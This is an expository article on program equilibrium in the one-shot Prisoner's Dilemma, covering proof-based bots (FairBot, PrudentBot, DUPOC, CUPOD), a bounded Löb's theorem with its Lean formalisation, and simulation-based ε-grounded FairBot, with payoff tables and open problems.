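Barasz and colleagues also show that PrudentBot must consider how its opponent treats a third program in order to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how opponents act towards it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with it. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so the agent cannot tell the two opponents apart and must cooperate with both.

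One can find the outcome of a match by substituting one agent's rule into the other's and solving the resulting equation. Let p be the statement that the first of two FairBots cooperates. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that the second does, and the second cooperates exactly when PA proves p, so p ↔ □□p, where □ means "PA proves". In provability logic, every equation of this kind has exactly one solution, called a fixed point, up to provable equivalence. Here the solution is "true", so both FairBots cooperate.

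Solving these equations does not require searching for proofs. One can instead work out each agent's action at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting □P as true at a level if P is true at every lower level. At level 0, every □P is true, since there are no lower levels. The actions eventually stop changing, and the final ones are what the agents actually play. The table gives the first-named program's action at each level:

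| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

PA proves whatever holds at every level, and PA+1 proves whatever holds from level 1 upwards. FairBot's defection against DefectBot starts at level 1, so PA+1 can prove it and PA cannot. PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot therefore ignores level 0. Against CooperateBot, the condition fails from level 2 upwards, because it depends on lower levels and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 1.

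LaVictoire and colleagues describe a Haskell program that computes these matches efficiently. Barasz and colleagues found PrudentBot only after they had such a program, according to the announcement of their paper. Their best earlier candidate, Masquerade, did not cooperate with the original FairBot. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applies the same kind of calculation to a version of FairBot based on the shorter cooperation argument.

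In 2026, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. As Duclaux and colleagues note, Berns's version places no limit on the length of the agents' proofs.

### Is there a best program?

No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the game to modal agents rules out opponents that react to X's text, but Barasz and colleagues found that three obstacles remain.

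Modal agents can reward or punish particular behaviour. If two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1.

Modal agents also miss some chances to exploit their opponents. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else would exploit JustBot and get 4. But JustBot behaves the same way as FairBot, so no modal agent can treat the two differently, and none can get more than 3 against JustBot.

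Finally, each modal agent can fail against opponents whose distinctive behavior appears only at high levels. WaitFairBot defects at every level up to some number K. At each level above K, it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated with it at every level from K up to that point. Suppose a modal agent ends up defecting against DefectBot. WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot up to level K, so if K is large enough, the agent defects at level K, and WaitFairBot then defects at every higher level. WaitFairBot does cooperate with CooperateBot, whatever the value of K.

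These results do not rule out every useful definition of a best modal agent, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether one exists. They consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot depends on whether defecting against CooperateBot is a good idea. Barasz and colleagues argue that feeling CooperateBot deserves cooperation in return, because it always cooperates, treats it too much like a person. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting their friends. The virus has in effect cooperated by not mutating into something that would make them much sicker, but nobody would repay it by infecting their friends.

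Anything that does not predict a player's actions behaves like CooperateBot or DefectBot. The announcement of Barasz and colleagues' paper warns against making concessions to anything of this kind, such as a rock that happened not to fall on you. It adds that a player may care about the other party's welfare, but if the player then prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting them, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

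Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. A length-limited version of FairBot usually coexisted with CooperateBot, since the two cooperate and get equal payoffs. DefectBot can then exploit the CooperateBots. CooperateBot could not spread in a population of PrudentBots, because it would get 0 against them while they got 3 against each other.

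Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise. In Filan's interview, he argues that if someone familiar with program games submits CooperateBot, it may be part of a larger plan. The player might have chosen at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. An opponent that exploits CooperateBot then loses out against the second program, which defects against it.

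Suppose the player chooses only between CooperateBot and the program that checks how opponents treat CooperateBot, with equal probability. PrudentBot gets 4 from CooperateBot and 1 from the checker, averaging 2.5. FairBot gets 3 from each. The best reply is to cooperate with CooperateBot and exploit the checker, averaging 3.5, so the full plan needs a longer list of programs.

An opponent is safe to exploit if it would still cooperate when the player defected. In a repeated game, the player can test this by defecting once, but a one-shot game allows no such trial. PrudentBot instead considers how the opponent treats a different program, DefectBot, a test Oesterheld calls "hacky".

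Filan suggests a more direct test, in which the program first looks for a proof that "if I defect, the opponent will cooperate" and defects if it finds one. A program that uses this test and otherwise acts like CIMCIC exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copies. Against a copy, the statement amounts to "I cooperate", since both copies act alike. If PA proved this, the program would defect and PA would have proved a falsehood, so there is no such proof and the copies cooperate.

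But this program and FairBot defect against each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the program will, which would require proving that the program's test finds no proof. As Oesterheld points out in the interview, PA cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot avoids the problem because its cooperation depends only on finding proofs, not on failing to find one.

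Whether PrudentBot is a better choice than FairBot depends on the likely opponents. PrudentBot scores 1 more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 less against each checker, so if the two programs do equally well against everyone else, PrudentBot is better when CooperateBots are more than twice as common as checkers. That is probably the case in tournaments, where Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of entries fundamentally do not work and that very few use elaborate schemes. He would expect a trick, though, if an expert on program games submitted what looked like CooperateBot.

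## Proof search with a length limit

FairBot has to find out whether a proof exists, and no program can do that in every case, because such a program would solve the halting problem. To learn whether some computation M ever finishes, we could use it to check whether PA proves that M finishes. If M does finish, PA proves it by following the run step by step. If M never finishes, PA has no such proof, because it proves only true statements.

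Trying proofs one after another doesn't help either, because a FairBot built that way would soon find a proof that CooperateBot cooperates but would search forever against DefectBot. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed much of this theory. MIRI reports that some readers objected to the theory's reliance on halting oracles and doubted that all of the results would carry over to finite computations.

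DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") avoids the problem by limiting the length of the proofs it considers:

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent's text):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
       the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k):
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

Only finitely many texts have k symbols or fewer, so the search always ends. DUPOC is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

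The limit makes DUPOC miss some cooperators. With k = 10 it defects even against CooperateBot, because ten symbols are too few to prove anything about a program. A larger k fixes this. Duclaux and colleagues show that a single proof, of length N, establishes that CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) for every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k down, which is roughly log k, so the proof fits once k is somewhat larger than N. DUPOC also defects against any opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit, even if that opponent would cooperate.

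### Löb's theorem for short proofs

The argument that two FairBots cooperate used Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch (2016) proved a version that does, published in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. In the form used by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, it concerns a statement p[k] about a number k, and a computable limit f(k) that increases with k and grows faster than log k. Write □_n P for "P has a proof of at most n symbols". The theorem is:

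If the system proves that □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for every k above some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for every k above k₂.

The proof system must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. For every proof of n symbols, the system must also contain a proof that the first one is valid, and the length of this second proof must be at most a constant times n.

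For two DUPOCs, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and the program cooperates, so p[k] is true. The proof system can verify this from the program's text, so the theorem applies and gives one proof that p[k] holds for every k above k₂. Specialising that proof to a given k again adds only about log k symbols, so for large enough k the resulting proof is within the limit, and each program finds it and plays C.

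The theorem's proof follows that of Löb's theorem, but with a count of symbols. For DUPOC, choose a length m much smaller than k but much larger than log k, and let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof of at most m symbols, then p[k]".

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof of at most m symbols. Checking that proof inside the system and combining the result with Ψ gives a proof of p[k]. This is longer than m, but it still has fewer than k symbols.
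2. DUPOC(k) then finds the proof and cooperates, so p[k] is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish Ψ. Written out formally, they depend on k only through the numbers they mention, so for large k they take fewer than m symbols.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof of at most m symbols, and p[k] follows.

The condition on f(k) comes from step 3. The proof has to include k, so it would not fit if the limit grew more slowly than the number of digits in k.

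The theorem guarantees that a threshold k₂ exists but does not give its size. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem a version that would track how long each proof must be, so that one could compute a large enough k for a given match.

They also show that programs can cooperate without being certain that the other will. A probabilistic DUPOC cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. If k is large and q is at least 1/2, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.95, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.9025.

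### The cost of searching

Critch and colleagues' example code tries every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. It uses Python's set of 100 printable characters, so there are 10¹² strings of six characters. Under Fortnow's suggested discount for computing time, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 1.1 trillion steps. The search would pass that point soon after starting on strings of seven characters, and a proof about two programs is far longer than seven characters.

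But the theorem depends only on which proofs exist, so the programs may search through them in any order. If the first string each program tries is the proof that they cooperate, both finish in a fraction of a second. Practical theorem provers use heuristics to guide their search, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs written with such tools could cooperate on an ordinary computer. The more the two programs may differ, the harder it is to guess in advance where the proof is.

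Duclaux and colleagues consider running the full searches impractical. They determine what the programs do by proving theorems about them from outside.

### Why two CUPODs defect

CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt:

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent's text):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
       the opponent defects against CUPOD(k):
        play D
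    else:
        play C
```

CUPOD never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects too. It looks more cooperative than DUPOC, and one would expect two CUPODs to cooperate with each other.

The natural argument that both copies cooperate goes like this. To defect, one copy must prove that the other defects, which the other does only if it proves that the first defects, and so on. A proof that spelled out this whole regress would be infinitely long, so no proof of k symbols exists, both searches fail, and both programs cooperate by default. The programs are deterministic and always halt, so each has exactly one output, even though C and D might seem equally consistent.

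For large k, that output is D. Let p[k] be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and the program defects, so p[k] is true. As before, the bounded theorem then gives a proof that both programs defect. The argument from the regress fails because a proof can use a sentence that refers to itself, like Ψ, instead of spelling out each level.

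The same mistaken reasoning leads people to expect that two DUPOCs will defect. Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

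A larger proof limit therefore makes two CUPODs worse off. With k = 10, neither can prove anything about the other, so both cooperate and get 3. With a large enough k, each proves that the other defects, so both defect and get 1. Two DUPOCs instead go from 1 each to 3 each. Critch and colleagues suggest that two human organisations may likewise be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, and that opening their internal rules to each other could end the arrangement. They suggest that institutions expecting to reveal their inner workings should first move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones. This is an analogy, since organisations don't search for formal proofs, but the mechanism only requires each side to act on a confident prediction about the other.

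### Proving a conditional

CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, also has a version limited to proofs of at most k symbols. Its condition for cooperating is weaker than DUPOC's, but it is still unexploitable. If it cooperates, the implication it proved is true, so the opponent cooperates too. It cooperates with its own copies for large k.

Critch and colleagues show that CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 symbols that both cooperate. Adding a few lines turns it into a proof of CIMCIC's conditional, and adding a few different lines turns it into the proof that DUPOC looks for. Because the original proof uses at most half the limit, both extended proofs fit within k, so both programs cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling with f(k) = k/2, and the bounded theorem supplies the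 proof.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The programs' apparent symmetry does not prove that they take opposite actions, because swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. If the proof system coded C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection. One program's proof search could then succeed while the other's failed.

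The 2022 paper specified only the efficiency of its proof system. Duclaux and colleagues instead build a concrete system, S, in which the symmetry is exact. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, and an extra axiom that either c_C = 0 and c_D = 1, or c_C = 1 and c_D = 0. S also includes the version of this axiom with the two constants exchanged. The axiom leaves open which action has which number. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

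Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in S gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement with the same number of symbols. The exchange doesn't change the axioms of arithmetic, because they don't contain either constant. It turns the axiom about actions into its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. The rules of logic apply in the same way to any constant. Duclaux and colleagues call this operation transposition.

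Applying it to statements about programs takes some care, because S can refer to a program only by a number that encodes its text, and exchanging c_C and c_D in a sentence would leave an ordinary numeral for that number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore write each program's name as an expression that contains the action constants, built so that exchanging the constants turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

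When the two programs meet, DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. Transposing that statement gives "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD tries to prove. Either both searches succeed or both fail:

- If both succeed, DUPOC plays C and CUPOD plays D.
- If both fail, DUPOC plays D and CUPOD plays C.

The first case is impossible, because DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates even though CUPOD defects. So both searches fail and the outcome is (D, C), which gives DUPOC 4 and CUPOD 0. This holds for every k, which settles the conjecture for S. The argument as written would not work in a proof system that treats the two actions unequally.

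The table gives the row program's action first, for programs with the same large k that search for proofs in S:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | undecided |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | undecided | C, C |

Two DUPOCs are a program equilibrium for the same reason that two FairBots are. Two CUPODs are not an equilibrium, because each player gets 1 and either could get 3 by switching to CooperateBot or 4 by switching to DUPOC.

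### A computer-checked version

Duclaux and colleagues formalised S, the programs and the outcomes of their matches in Lean 4, the current version of the proof-checking language that Berns used for modal agents. Unlike Berns's work, theirs tracks proof lengths. It has about 159,000 lines and around 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The human researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verified every theorem, so a proof's correctness does not depend on who or what wrote it.

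The kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended. A sceptical reader still has to check ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of a program playing an action, and has to trust an existing Lean library of mathematical logic.

About 96,000 of the lines are for a single step, which bounds the length of the proof needed to verify another proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a system can verify a proof of n symbols with a proof of length proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for S the length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This weaker bound is enough because the argument for the bounded theorem verifies only proofs whose length is a power of log k, and the sixteenth power of that length is still far below k when k is large.

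### Corrections and answers to the 2022 paper

The formalisation also exposed an error. Critch and colleagues had defined DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent") to pre-empt exploitation. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. They listed its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise with the answer (C, C).

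Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead to a proof of this conditional, which would make DIMCID defect. This holds whatever the opponent does, so the bounded theorem implies that DIMCID always defects. The correct answer to the exercise is (D, C).

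CIMCIC's conditional is also true whenever CIMCIC defects, but this causes no problem. If S had a short proof that CIMCIC defects, CIMCIC would find a proof of its conditional and cooperate, so S would have proved something false.

The result about DIMCID also answers what happens when DUPOC plays DIMCID, another question the 2022 paper left open. DIMCID defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DUPOC therefore defects too.

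Critch and colleagues had also asked whether PrudentBot has a version with a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that cooperates if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, with each proof at most k symbols long. For large k, it exploits CooperateBot as intended. It is undecided whether it cooperates with DUPOC, or even with copies of itself.

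### Proving that a search fails

DUPOC defects against DefectBot only because its proof search fails, and this failure is hard for PrudentBot to verify. PrudentBot needs a proof that no proof of at most k symbols shows that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot's own proof must also fit within k symbols. S can always prove this by checking every candidate of up to k symbols, but that proof, written out in full, is exponentially long in k.

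Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that S cannot always prove within k symbols what a program does after a failed search for proofs of up to that length. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, which means that "AntiBot defects against itself" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

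Individual cases may still have short proofs. CupodTrollBot, for example, defects if it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly that of CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC it finds no such proof and cooperates. If DUPOC can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails, both cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets 4.

Questions like this one are related to how hard it is to prove in S that S has no short contradictions. A contradiction proves everything, so if S had one with slightly fewer than k symbols, adding a few symbols would turn it into the proof CupodTrollBot searches for, and the search would succeed. A proof that the search fails can therefore be extended by a few lines into a proof that S has no such contradiction.

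Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Gödel's theorem prevents S from proving Con(n) for all n at once, but S can prove it for each particular n. It is not known whether S has a proof of Con(n) that is only about n symbols long, a question Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. If DUPOC finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot for every large k, then S does have such a proof.

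The known bounds are consistent with either answer. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a theory's shortest proof of its own Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and later work showed that polynomially many in n are enough (Pudlák, *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, 2016). *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the same two bounds for Peano Arithmetic. If the proof system has a rule for naming an object once it is known to exist, the lower bound rises to about n/log² n, which is still slightly below n. Related questions are extremely hard. Pudlák notes that showing that some sufficiently weaker theory has no polynomial-length proofs of the original theory's Con(n) would imply P ≠ NP.

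The polynomial upper bound suggests a partial remedy for PrudentBot. If its second search could use polynomially more symbols than the first, it could find the proof that DUPOC defects against DefectBot. The unlimited PrudentBot similarly uses a stronger system, PA+1, for that check. Duclaux and colleagues' version uses the same limit for both searches.

Their largest program library has twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on proofs of this kind. One of the nine is CUPOD against CIMCIC, another open question from 2022. If CIMCIC can prove its conditional within k symbols, both cooperate. If it cannot, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither search succeeds, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed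 the match to these three outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues show that if either search succeeds, S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols for n just below k. For the population simulations, they assume that the searches in all nine pairs fail, then repeat the analysis of their eight main programs with the opposite assumption.

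## Programs that simulate each other and stop at random

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result needs no proofs. It works well if only one player uses it: if player 1 announces such a program before player 2 chooses, player 2 gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if both players submit it, the two programs run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a biased coin:

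```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent's text):
    with probability ε:
        play C
    otherwise:
        run the opponent on my text
        play whatever it plays
```

Here ε is a small number such as 0.1. An earlier forum post described a version that queries an oracle for the opponent's probability of cooperating instead of running the opponent.

### Why two copies halt and cooperate

When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each time a program runs, it has probability ε of playing C without running the other, which ends the chain. The chain lasts more than n runs with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

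The last program in the chain plays C. Each program above it copies the move of the program it ran, up to the program the player submitted. Both players therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

Without the coin, mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both consistent with copying. The coin rules out mutual defection. If the two programs cooperate with probabilities c₁ and c₂, then

c₁ = ε + (1 − ε)c₂ and c₂ = ε + (1 − ε)c₁,

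and the only solution is c₁ = c₂ = 1. If the programs instead played D when the coin came up, the only solution would be c₁ = c₂ = 0, and both would always defect.

With ε = 0.1, computing one player's action takes one run 10% of the time, two runs 9% of the time and three runs 8.1% of the time. The average number of runs, m, satisfies m = 1 + (1 − ε)m, because there is always one run, and a new chain follows it with probability 1 − ε. So m = 1/ε, which is ten runs here. About half of all chains end within seven runs. About one in 200 takes more than 50 runs, and one in 38,000 takes more than 100. The other player's action requires a separate chain, so a match takes 20 runs on average.

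The players don't need to use the same ε. Oesterheld notes in the 2022 paper on compatibility that one of them can even use ε = 0, which makes it the plain copying program, as long as the other's ε is positive.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Suppose player 2 submits an ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1 submits some program that cooperates with probability c when it receives that bot's text. The bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 if the opponent cooperates and another 1 if they themselves defect, so player 1 expects

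3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

Player 1's expected payoff rises with c exactly when ε is below 2/3. Player 1 then does best with c = 1, which gives 3, and a copy of the bot achieves that. At ε = 2/3, every program gets 3 against the bot, so the pair is still an equilibrium. Above 2/3, the bot cooperates so often without simulating Player 1 that Player 1 does better by defecting.

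The bound on ε depends on the payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. The bot cooperates in return with probability 1 − ε, so cooperation is worthwhile if 3(1 − ε) is more than 1. If cooperating raised the opponent's payoff by only 1.1, ε could be at most 1/11, and an average chain would take at least 11 runs.

The bot copies the opponent's probability of cooperating, not the opponent's action. The simulated opponent flips its own coins, so it may cooperate when the real opponent defects. One run is enough to copy the probability, and the expected payoffs depend only on the two players' probabilities of cooperating.

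DefectBot takes advantage of the coin. Against it, the bot cooperates with probability ε and gets 1 − ε on average, while DefectBot gets 1 + 3ε. No opponent can do more damage than this, because the bot's expected payoff against an opponent that cooperates with probability c is 1 − ε + (2 + ε)c. FairBot and DUPOC never get less than 1, so they are slightly safer. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer:

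| ε | Average runs per action against a copy | Bot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 3 |

### Tit for tat in a one-shot game

Tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld argues that the ε-grounded FairBot does much the same thing in a single-round game. The innermost run, where the coin ends the chain, corresponds to the first round, and each program further out responds to the round before. Only the action from the last round counts.

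The payoffs also match. Suppose tit for tat plays an opponent that always defects, in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability 0.1 and so lasts ten rounds on average. Tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 9. The opponent gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 13. Dividing by ten gives 0.9 and 1.3, the payoffs in the table. The same bound applies too, since tit for tat sustains cooperation in this game only if the chance of ending after each round is at most 2/3.

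The same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot game. Let π be a strategy that has an opening move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move:

```
ε-grounded πBot(opponent's text):
    with probability ε:
        play π's opening move
    otherwise:
        run the opponent on my text
        play π's response to the action it returns
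```

Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from. One is exploitability, which measures how much more an opponent can get than the player using the strategy. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, the opponent gets 4ε(1 − c) more, which is at most 4ε.

In games with several degrees of cooperation, π might respond to each move with a slightly more cooperative one. Suppose each player can contribute any whole number from 0 to 10, and π opens with 0 and then contributes one more than the opponent did, up to 10. Two such programs reach 10 whenever the chain has at least ten runs after the first, which happens 35% of the time with ε = 0.1 and 90% with ε = 0.01. A strategy that builds up cooperation gradually therefore needs a small ε.

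### What one remembered move cannot do

The only information a πBot has about the past is the opponent's last simulated move, so it cannot play some well-known strategies. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats the player's own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it also needs the player's own last move.

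If the program tried to get this information by running itself as well as the opponent, each run would usually start two more. For small ε, the runs would multiply faster than the coin flips could end them.

The short memory also limits which equilibria two πBots can reach. Cooper and colleagues use a trust game as an example. Player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and return $2, or be charitable and return $4.

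| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is charitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

If player 1 always sends and player 2 is charitable half the time, each expects $3. Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows this outcome, but πBots cannot sustain it. Player 1's program sees only one move by player 2, and that move is greedy half the time. To send every time, the program must send even after seeing a greedy move, so player 2 could be greedy every time and get $4.

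The same argument rules out the unequal equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3. Player 1's program would have to cooperate in response to a defection, so player 2 would always defect. To enforce a ratio, a program must check more than one move, as Cooper and colleagues' later programs can.

### Running the opponent instead of understanding it

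The ε-grounded FairBot only needs to be able to run its opponent and never analyses the opponent's text, so differences in spaces, comments and variable names don't matter. A program can be easy to run but very hard to prove anything about, and Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example.

Simulation can also settle matches that are difficult for proof search. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's, and it is unknown whether DUPOC can prove within its length limit that this search for a proof fails. The ε-grounded FairBot runs the search by simulating CupodTrollBot. The search finds no proof, so CupodTrollBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does the same. This could take enormously long, since CupodTrollBot may have to check every possible proof up to its length limit.

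On the other hand, a proof covers every possible run of the opponent, while a simulation shows only one. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates 55% of the time. In 27.5% of games it cooperates while the opponent defects, which never happens to FairBot. The ε-grounded FairBot still averages 1.95, well above the 1 from mutual defection.

Oesterheld calls these equilibria robust in the paper's title but does not formally define the word. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says the work proves that they are ordinary Nash equilibria, and that robustness remains an intuitive idea, mainly that harmless changes to a program should not destroy cooperation. A game theorist who saw the later work at a conference found it strange that nobody had formalised the idea.

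### Running time

Most of the computation in a match between two copies is wasted, because the programs just call each other back and forth until a coin flip ends the chain of simulations. Filan contrasts this with proof-based programs, which have no stopping probability ε and so do not slow down as ε shrinks.

Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could avoid most of the computation. It could draw the length of the chain from the geometric distribution, take the opening move of whichever program comes last, and apply the two programs' responses in turn, without making the calls. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the opening move is C and each program responds by copying, so the compiler could output C immediately. The compiler would have to recognise a particular pattern in the code, but not search for proofs in general.

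Long chains are a bigger problem if the opponent limits how long it runs simulations. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. BudgetBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot unless the chain takes too long. Suppose one second is enough for 20 runs of the ε-grounded FairBot. BudgetBot then defects 12% of the time if ε = 0.1, and 82% of the time if ε = 0.01. Making ε smaller to protect against DefectBot therefore makes cooperation with BudgetBot less likely.

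A commenter on the post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, some of which it can pass on to the simulations it starts. This would limit the total time, but each program would still need a rule for what to play when its allowance runs out.

The post tries to avoid nested simulations. Its first program runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The ε-grounded FairBot passes this test after two nested calls. But an opponent can detect the test by running whichever program it faces on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, while the testing program tries to run the empty input and crashes. The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the testing program, so it passes the test and then gets a payoff of 4 in the real game.

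The post's second program edits the opponent's code, replacing each call that runs the second program with the answer C. It cooperates if the edited code can no longer defect. This test identifies the ε-grounded FairBot as safe without running it. However, two copies of the second program defect against each other because neither contains a call that the edit would replace, so the test can't show that either is safe.

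### Opponents that detect simulation or never halt

The ε-grounded FairBot avoids the weakness of the first program in that post by simulating how the opponent plays against FairBot itself. The simulated opponent receives the same text as the real one, so it cannot detect whether it is being simulated. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game that ends at random, in which players never know whether they are in the last round.

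The equilibrium depends on the opponent being unable to tell a simulation from the real game. An opponent that could tell the difference would cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game. The bot would then always cooperate, and the opponent would get 4. This cannot happen in the formal program game, because a program's action depends only on the programs' texts and its own coin flips. In a real programming language, a program might find out what called it or read a clock, so whoever runs the game would have to block access to such information.

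If an opponent runs forever, the bot does too, unless its coin comes up at the start. If a program that never halts counts as playing D, such an opponent does exactly as well as DefectBot and gets 1 + 3ε. This is at most 3 as long as ε is at most 2/3, so never halting brings no advantage. A different rule could change the result, for example by giving a player whose program never halts a payoff above 3.

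An opponent can cause this problem without containing an infinite loop. If it simulates the ε-grounded FairBot twice each time it runs, the simulations can multiply and the match may never end, even though the opponent would halt against any program that doesn't simulate it.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Filan finds this disappointing. Oesterheld points out that tit for tat does the same in the repeated game, and people still consider it reasonable.

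The program could start by checking whether the opponent ever looks at the other player's code, and defect if it doesn't. Oesterheld thinks tournament entrants should use many such checks, but finds them unsatisfying because each one catches only a particular kind of CooperateBot.

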